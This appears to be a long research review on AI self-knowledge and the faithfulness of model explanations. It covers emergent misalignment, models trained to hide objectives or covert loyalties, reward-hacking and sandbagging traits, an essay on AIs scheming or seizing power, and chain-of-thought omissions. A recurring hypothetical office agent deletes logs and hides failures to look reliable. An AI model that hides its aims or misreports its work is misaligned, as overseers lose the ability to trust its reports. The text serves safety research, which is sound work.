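In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then realigned the models by finetuning them again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Some questions were indirect. For example, a model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages,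 each of which stood for a trait.

They also measured the models' behavior by having each model reply ten times to each of 320 provocative prompts. GPT-4.1 graded the replies for harm, and only the worst reply to each prompt counted. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on scales from 0 to 1. Before any finetuning, measured harmfulness was 0.07 and the self-ratings were close to zero.

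| Finetuning | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and harmfulness measured from behaviour was 0.79. Training stage probably accounts for much of this correlation, because untouched models score low on both measures and misaligned ones score high. Even crude self-knowledge would therefore produce a high correlation.

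The realigned trivia models are more informative, because their self-ratings did not always match their behaviour. The full-sized GPT-4.1 became nearly harmless again, at 0.18. The averages imply that the two smaller versions improved only from about 0.67 to 0.55, yet their self-ratings dropped as if the realignment had worked. A developer who asked one of these smaller models whether its realignment had succeeded would have received false reassurance.

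### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), which shares a researcher with the earlier work, tested more kinds of harmful finetuning and found that the agreement often does not hold. The experiment produced six misaligned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. Each version read descriptions of two AI systems, one plainly aligned and the other plainly misaligned, and chose which system it resembled more.

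Three of the six models were trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs, and for about nine in ten test questions they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. The other three were trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice. They chose the aligned description every time, but by the same measure they replied harmfully to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar but less sharp division in Llama 3.1 70B.

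The models showed the same split when they judged their own replies. Each model was given one of its real replies and an invented alternative, and picked the one it would be more likely to write. The financial-advice model picked 99% of its very harmful replies. The insecure-code model picked only 14% of its very harmful replies, though it picked 97% of its harmless ones.

This doesn't contradict the finding that models trained on insecure code report writing it, because a model could accurately report that and still describe itself as a cautious assistant. The disagreement with Vaugrante's results is also smaller than it looks. The three models that called themselves aligned rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had rated themselves similarly, at 0.36. A scale can register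 a partial shift in self-description that a choice between two extremes would miss, so developers should not rely on one format.

Self-ratings may also be weaker evidence after harmful finetuning, because an extreme rating could partly reflect a change in how the model answers questionnaires. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models fill in questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful finetuning, the models' answers were more all-or-nothing, and they varied more when a model answered the same question again as the same character.

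### Agreement without self-inspection

Weckauff and colleagues use the persona selection model, proposed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, to explain why some models admit to being misaligned. On this account, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Training on examples of bad medical advice makes a malicious assistant more likely, because a person who gives such advice is more likely to do other harm. If someone asks this assistant what it is like, the model writes what a malicious character would write. Its answer matches its behavior because the same character produces both, so the model need not examine its internal states or past behavior.

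Agreement of this kind would still be useful to a developer if it were dependable, because a model playing a malicious character that admits its malice is easy to catch. But the character can also be a liar or a hypocrite, and a model that plays it faithfully will then deny the harm.

The account does not explain the three harmful models that called themselves aligned. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful conduct without much affecting those behind self-description. A preliminary look at the activations supports this. They found one direction that tracks harmful behaviour and another that tracks self-assessment, and the two were nearly perpendicular in every model, including the ones whose self-descriptions matched their conduct. It remains unknown why training on insecure code or legal advice leaves self-description mostly intact.

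### Training models to admit hidden objectives

A model may know about a trait and deny it. Li and colleagues tried to remove the denial by finetuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects, none of which involved secret aims. The model gave a false answer in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct.

They tested the finetuned model on four long tasks in which its instructions contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The finetuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to having one in at most 1% of cases where there was none. Finetuning raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0 to 0.98.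 Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

The training worked only if the model had learned to make the mistakes itself. Training it to disown mistakes that someone else had placed in the conversation had little effect. The model's admissions also had to match what it believed. Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit real errors on questions it reliably got wrong. This suggests that the model had learned something like saying what it believes, not just a habit of confessing.

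However, the model could read the hidden objective in its prompt, so admitting it required candour but no knowledge of its own dispositions. In a variant, the finetuned model answered questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced, and it still did far better than GPT-4.1 itself. The admissions also described what the instructions demanded, whether or not the model had managed to do it. Some of the effect may be disobedience, since the finetuned model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to objectives learned in training.

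In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have a known trait, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small add-on to the network, so that any of these copies would describe its own trait when questioned. The main test used models with traits that the adapter had not been trained on.

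Those included 56 models from a benchmark called AuditBench, which hide traits such as covert loyalty to a country and were trained not to confess. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their trait correctly at least once. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the trait 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool, a modest gain over methods that don't depend on self-description.

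Another test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automated grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. It never reported their shared purpose, which was to get a high score. An office agent might similarly report that it deletes logs and renames failed tasks, but not that it does so to look reliable.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original Llama, which had none of the implanted traits, the model often described traits from the adapter's training. Two models that deliberately underperform on tests reported doing so in 33% of their answers, but other misaligned models also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. A developer can use an admission obtained this way to decide what to test for, but still needs the test to find out whether the model behaves as it reported.

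### From implanted traits to ordinary ones

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have, because even a very small adapter works fairly well. It is unclear whether models have similar knowledge of traits from ordinary training, but one of the team's experiments comes close to testing this. The researchers started with a model that already had a hidden trait and trained the adapter on further finetuned copies of that model, but never trained the adapter to report the original trait. They tested two traits, including passing off hardcoded test answers as real solutions. The models described these traits in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the trait was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the rate was 0%.

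Some ability to report older traits remained, but it was much weaker. Even these traits came from deliberate finetuning. A habit of hiding failures that arose in ordinary training would probably come from rewards spread over many kinds of task and mixed with the rewards that produced other habits. It might leave no compact pattern that an adapter could describe.

Ordinary training might also reward an agent for reporting finished work regardless of how it did the work, while teaching it to describe itself as honest. Its conduct would then change while its self-description stayed the same or became more flattering. Weckauff's insecure-code model shows that conduct and self-description can diverge even when experimenters instil the harmful trait on purpose.

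I therefore think the successes with implanted traits show that models can sometimes describe a disposition nobody has described to them, but give little reason to trust a model that denies having one. Blandfort and Pawar found that models described their ordinary dispositions in generic terms, which supports this caution.

### Dispositions that a model doesn't know it has

The essay *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers an AI that sincerely expects to behave well but doesn't. It calls an AI "unknowingly misaligned" if human overseers can predict its future egregious behaviour more confidently than it can. For example, an AI that had never considered seizing power might decide to do so once it realised it could. An AI might also have a secret loyalty that a password activates, or its values might change after long reflection.

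According to the essay, an AI can be dangerous before it knows its own aims. If it suspects that it might turn out to have some long-term goal, it already has a reason to scheme by behaving well in training and gaining influence. Other AIs might misbehave out of habit, without any plan. An AI may also fail to recognise itself as misaligned after its first offence. Copies of a model may share no memory of what the others did, and an AI that cheats on a coding test may not see this as a sign that it would do something far worse.

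An AI could be poor at introspection and good at hacking or persuasion, so it seems wrong to object that an AI with so little self-knowledge would be too weak to do much harm. A better objection is that such an AI would be easier to catch, since it wouldn't know it had anything to hide. The essay concedes some of this but points out that several safeguards would fail. A lie detector would register nothing when the AI promised to behave, training it to confess would produce no confession, and its chain of thought might never mention what it was going to do.

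The essay estimates a 4.5% chance that a misaligned AI in the near future would not know it was misaligned. This is the product of three rough guesses: 25% that it can't introspect on its values, 30% that it can't work them out from its past behaviour or by reflection, and 60% that humans can discover them through experiments it can't run itself. The risk is higher for a developer who relies on questioning the AI, because the answers of an AI that doesn't know its values are worthless whether or not humans can discover them. Without the last condition, the same guesses give 7.5%. The 25% also looks low to me, because the essay notes that successful introspection often depends on special training.

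The estimate also assumes that a misaligned AI pursues its goals fairly consistently across contexts. One reader commented that the argument becomes much easier to accept without this assumption. A model may adopt many personas over a long task, and the one that answers questions may have no insight into the others, even if it knows its own current state well. The essay's author agreed. In a test chat, the office agent's developer would question the persona that appears in short, calm conversations, and its honest answer might not apply to the one that emerges after hours of failed merges.

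## Faithful explanations and confabulated ones

After the office agent deletes an error log, its developer can ask why it did so instead of asking about its character in general. The answer helps predict what the agent will do in future only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that actually caused the deletion. An answer can have other merits that are easy to mistake for faithfulness.

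Suppose the firm has replayed the failed merge many times and found that the agent deletes the log when its folder is named "scratch" and leaves it alone otherwise. If the agent says, "I deleted it because the folder's name was 'scratch'", its explanation is faithful, although many managers would consider it a poor excuse.

The explanation "The disk was nearly full, so I removed files that nobody would need" is more plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model still deletes the files when the scenario is replayed with an empty disk. Plausibility depends on what the reader expects, and those expectations did not influence the deletion.

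The agent might instead say, "I remove all logs when I finish a task." It could repeat this false explanation every time the developer asks. Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are true, as Blandfort and Pawar's repeated forecasts showed.

An explanation is sincere if the model says what its own information supports. "I thought the manager wanted a tidy workspace" would be a confabulation if it were sincere but wrong. If the model had information that the folder's name was decisive and hid it, the same sentence would be a lie.

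Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, distinguishes an explanation's coherence, which a reader can judge from the explanation alone, from its grounding, which requires the stated causes to match the real ones. He borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's contrast between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that language models may be better at lovely explanations because they learn to write what people find compelling. He had models tune software and explain their changes. When the relevant causes were hard to observe, the changes often worked although the explanations were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. When the causes were easy to observe, the explanations were often right although the changes failed, a gap of 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both cases.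 Because they concerned how software behaves, not why the model had acted, this is only indirect evidence about self-explanation.

### Reasons for preferring identical stockings

People also give unfaithful explanations of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments run in shops and presented as consumer surveys. In one, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. The right-most item also did best when 378 people compared four different nightgowns. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

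In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports bore little relation to the real influence. For some words no one reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

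Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering how it came about. On this account, people would say they liked a pair of stockings for its softness rather than its place on the table, because softness seems a more plausible reason.

This proposal implies that an outsider should explain a person's behavior as well as that person does. Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. The correlations between the two groups'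 answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98.

The intelligence ratings show that people can explain themselves faithfully without privileged access if the common theory happens to fit their case. The outsiders served the same purpose as Blandfort and Pawar's questions about AI agents in general, and the results were much the same.

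Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has weaknesses, several of which they point out themselves. A shopper may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper might really have found the last pair softer because she handled it last. "It felt softer" would then be a true report of her immediate reason, leaving out only what caused the feeling. Similarly, the office agent could be right that it was tidying up and have no information about why it started.

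The preference for the right-hand side may not be general either. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people chose from the middle, including experiments with highlighter pens and chairs. This matters little, because the argument depends only on position having some effect that people fail to report. A bigger problem is that group totals can't show which shoppers were swayed by position, since some of those who took the right-most pair would have taken it anyway.

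### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

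People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of the 354 trials in which faces were swapped (13%). The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. People detected swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

Everyone else explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters compared these explanations with those people gave for their real choices and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Some explanations of the swapped choices were certainly confabulated, because they cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Many were too general to classify. Johansson later told the British Psychological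 Society's digest that interviews with the participants had ruled out the possibility that they noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

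In choice blindness experiments, people explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had made. This gives developers reason to distrust confidence and detail as signs of a faithful explanation. It doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices were also false, a conclusion Johansson and colleagues mention only as a "radical reading" of their results.

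A developer could similarly edit a transcript so that the office agent appears to have deleted a log it actually kept. If the agent explains the invented deletion as readily as a real one, its explanations probably come from the transcript and general knowledge. Models don't always accept such edits. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 normally disowned the out-of-place words, although being asked whether it had meant to say them was itself a strong clue.

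### Reports during a task and reports after it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, so what they say while thinking aloud during a task is a usable record of the steps they pass through. When people are asked afterwards about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember and can only infer an answer.

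They found three faults with the earlier experiments. Some questions contained enough background for a person to answer without consulting memory. Others asked for information that had never been in memory, such as why a participant behaved differently from people in another group, whom the participant had not met. And in most studies, enough time passed between the act and the question for short-term memory to fade.

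Twenty years later, *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) tested both methods on human decision-making. Reports made during the task generally contained more material and gave more insight into the steps between the problem and the decision than reports made afterward. A report with more material isn't necessarily more accurate, but the result supports Ericsson and Simon on the value of asking early.

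But their reply implicitly concedes that reports made during a task can be accurate in everything they include and still omit the factor that decided the outcome. A shopper who had thought aloud at the table would presumably have mentioned knit and softness but not position, because she paid no attention to it.

A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, since the model writes it before answering. In one respect it is arguably more a part of the process than thinking aloud is, because the model reads its own text as it continues, so a number or plan it has written down can affect the next step. The text matters most when a problem is too long to solve without writing anything down. On shorter problems, the network can reach an answer within a few passes and write reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

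Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them and checking whether the final answer changed. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect varied substantially between tasks. Ericsson and Simon's point therefore seems to apply only partly to models. A developer should prefer the office agent's chain of thought from the night of the merge to an explanation it gives the next morning, but the chain of thought may also omit the real cause.

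### Planted hints

Researchers measure such omissions by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, with models that reasoned only when prompted to. They biased the prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models behaved much like the stocking shoppers. According to Young, the biases systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the biases.

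Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also examined training that rewarded models for following hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If the office agent's training rewarded it for reporting finished work, its explanations might likewise leave out that influence.

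Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. According to its judgments, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to how often they did so.

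Young's second scoring method first searched the text for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the acknowledgement rate for each method.

| What the hint told the model | Changed answers | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
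| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most for the professor's opinion, probably because the word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. Many models apparently mentioned the professor's opinion and then presented the answer as their own conclusion. The office agent's chain of thought could likewise mention that the manager will read the log, but give tidiness as the reason for deleting it. Whether that counts as faithful depends on how strictly one reads the definition, since the text mentions the manager but not as a cause of the deletion.

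DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because the rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, a developer can't assume it will hold in a new setting.

Some of the apparent omissions may also be correct, because a model can change its answer between two runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint gives a rough estimate of how often this happens, since it added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. Models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 such runs. If 186 of the 650 switches with the hint that cited an earlier conversation would have happened anyway, and the models rightly didn't mention the hint in those cases, the acknowledgement rate in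 the rest would be about 50% rather than 35.5%. The correction is small for the hints that changed thousands of answers.

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more readily than hints that appealed to an expert or to their own past answer. Young cites a related result by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This may be mildly reassuring, since a developer cares most about cues that involve wrongdoing. But an office agent could hide a failure because of quite ordinary pressure, such as a manager's wish to see a finished ledger, and the models were worst at acknowledging ordinary social pressure.

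The models' final answers mentioned the hints far less often than their chains of thought did. A word search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. That goes further than the evidence, because the prompt told the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning whatever it contains. Still, a developer who sees only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

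### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Planting a hint lets researchers identify one cause of a model's answer without looking inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers compared a model's explanation with the computation itself. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it gives the sum without writing any steps, and found two parallel routes. One approximated the sum. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95.

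When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This explanation is unfaithful, because the model had not carried anything, but it is plausible and consistent, and there is no reason to think it insincere.

Ericsson and Simon's account fits the case well. The model had written down no intermediate steps that it could recall, so it supplied the usual theory of how people add. If it had worked through the sum in writing, the carried digit would have been on the page and might have helped produce the answer. The tracing used a simplified substitute for the network, which may have missed parts of the computation, and it covered one small model that newer ones have replaced. But the case is a clear example of a model learning a skill and a description of that skill separately.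 Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry digits but no description of the methods the network developed.

### Six models misjudge a student's age

The models in the planted-hint experiments did not know that anyone had tampered with their questions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) studied what models say after learning that they were wrong. The October study used three handwritten answers, by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The boy's answer was the most formal and guarded, and the man's was a casual one about ice hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to the writers and state their confidence.

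In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. The table shows how accurate and confident each model was when it saw the answers without any background, and how often its explanations mentioned stereotyping.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
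| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, and it attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 90% of its attempts. Its explanations were also the most self-critical. For example, they listed enthusiasm for sport and a slip in grammar as details it had wrongly taken as signs of an adolescent. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't track the quality of its judgement, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

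The claim that a model's accuracy is unrelated to how often its explanations mention stereotyping rests mainly on DeepSeek V4. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.1. Without DeepSeek V4 it is 0.9, meaning that the more accurate models tended to mention stereotyping more often. Neither figure means much with so few models, but one model is a weak basis for a general rule.

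Lee measured the quality of the explanations by counting occurrences of a word stem, which can't distinguish a careful diagnosis from a stock apology. The experiment used three short texts on one topic, chosen so that their style would mislead about age, and had no human judges for comparison. The signed originals are now missing, so nobody can recheck the recorded ages against them. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply what it had said about its errors to a later attempt. Lee acknowledges these limits and does not claim that the model failed to learn.

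A more basic difficulty is that a model can judge poorly and still explain its judgements faithfully. Lee believes that the weaker models did treat formal writing as a sign of age. If so, DeepSeek V4's explanations were faithful, because they named the real cause of its mistakes. A model could have reached the same diagnosis by comparing its answers with the true ages, as any reader of the session could. But if the office agent accurately explains why it deletes logs, its explanation is still useful to the developer, even if the agent deletes another log the following week.

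Lee's data might allow a better test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said that the answers came from a community-college biology exam. A neutral label had no such effect, so the mention of the college probably caused some of the errors. Claude also had to explain its choices in those sessions, and a faithful explanation of the extra errors would have mentioned the college. Lee does not report how often Claude's explanations did so.

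## Testing an explanation by changing the situation

An explanation that names a cause also implies what would have happened without that cause. If the office agent says it deleted the error log because its instructions told it to leave the workspace clean, it should usually keep the log when the instructions don't mention cleaning. The developer can remove that line, replay the failed merge and see whether the agent keeps the log. This counterfactual test works whether or not the agent was sincere and however it arrived at its explanation.

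Each version of the instructions needs many replays. Suppose the firm replays the merge 50 times with the original instructions and 50 times without the line about cleaning. If the deletions fall from 40 to 2, the agent named something that does affect its behaviour. If they fall only to 38, the line probably made little difference, and the explanation looks like a confabulation or a lie. Another 50 replays with an unrelated line removed would show whether any change to the instructions has the same effect.

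The developer should also test causes that the agent didn't mention. The firm could keep the line about cleaning and add a sentence saying that nobody reads the logs. If the deletions then stop, the agent's explanation was at best incomplete, because it left out what the developer most needed to know, which is that the deletions depended on whether someone might read the logs.

The agent's explanation can be useful even though the replays reveal the causes directly, because the developer can't replay every possible change. A good explanation would help the developer choose which changes to try first and predict what the agent would do in situations that nobody has staged. Researchers can measure whether explanations help in these ways.

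### Measuring what an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on similar inputs. The paper's test has four steps.

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, usually another model, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, such as one about an older patient. It predicts how the first model will answer the new question.
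3. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation in front of it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The increase in the predictor's accuracy is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

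Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, it has risen by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalised gain is 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, zero means they don't help, and a negative score means they make the predictions less accurate.

The result depends heavily on the choice of new questions. If they differ too much from the original, the predictor needs to know things that the explanation didn't cover. For example, a model might say that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The predictor can't tell from this whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. Random edits can also produce nonsense, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues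 avoided both problems by pairing real records that differed in at most two features. The records came from seven public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and staff turnover. One of the seven contains moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, and the researchers handled it separately because its scenarios have a different structure.

This method has an advantage over planting hints, because a hint reveals nothing about a model that has learned to ignore it. A model should always respond to a relevant change in a patient's symptoms, however capable it becomes.

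### What the explanations of 18 models were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five models as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate on average. With GPT-5.2's explanations, their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of about 35%. Normalised gains ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, less than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 34%. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

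Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors as much, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access.

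Models' own explanations have a small but consistent advantage over those borrowed from other models. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for borrowed ones. Borrowed explanations therefore provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, and an even higher proportion for the other four families. The borrowed explanations all came from models in different families, so the experiment can't show whether another model from the same family would explain a model just as well as it explains itself.

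Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume too often that a changed detail would change the answer. Among cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B made this mistake 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. An explanation might reduce this mistake just by making the original answer seem well supported, even if it gave the wrong reasons for that answer. The two strongest predictors made the mistake less often to begin with, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A developer who uses a frontier model to predict the office agent's behaviour might gain even less from explanations.

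The average also doesn't show that some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The smallest models were at the top of the range, and GPT-5.2 was at 7.7%. The definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have been useless rather than misleading.

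One of GPT-5.2's explanations was clearly misleading. In a road dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle still required continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Its two choices fit a preference for sparing women much better than a preference for inaction. Each model answered each question only once, so GPT-5.2 might have answered differently on another try, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

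Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. For several small models, including every Gemma 3 model, the explanations made predictions worse. This is a bad sign for the office agent, because its choice between an honest report and a tidy result is closer to a moral dilemma than to a diagnosis. The income predictions showed less sign of concealment, since changing a person's race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to put their reasoning into words and are not hiding social bias. They also point out that their tasks gave models no clear reason to misreport.

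### Tracing odd behaviour to its causes

A patient's record contains perhaps eight facts, any of which could matter, but a working agent's prompt may run to thousands of words, and nobody knows in advance which of them affected the agent's behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated system that searches such prompts for causes in four stages.

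1. **Sample.** The model under study receives tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and writes 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in any single response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs between 5 and 15 of these experiments.
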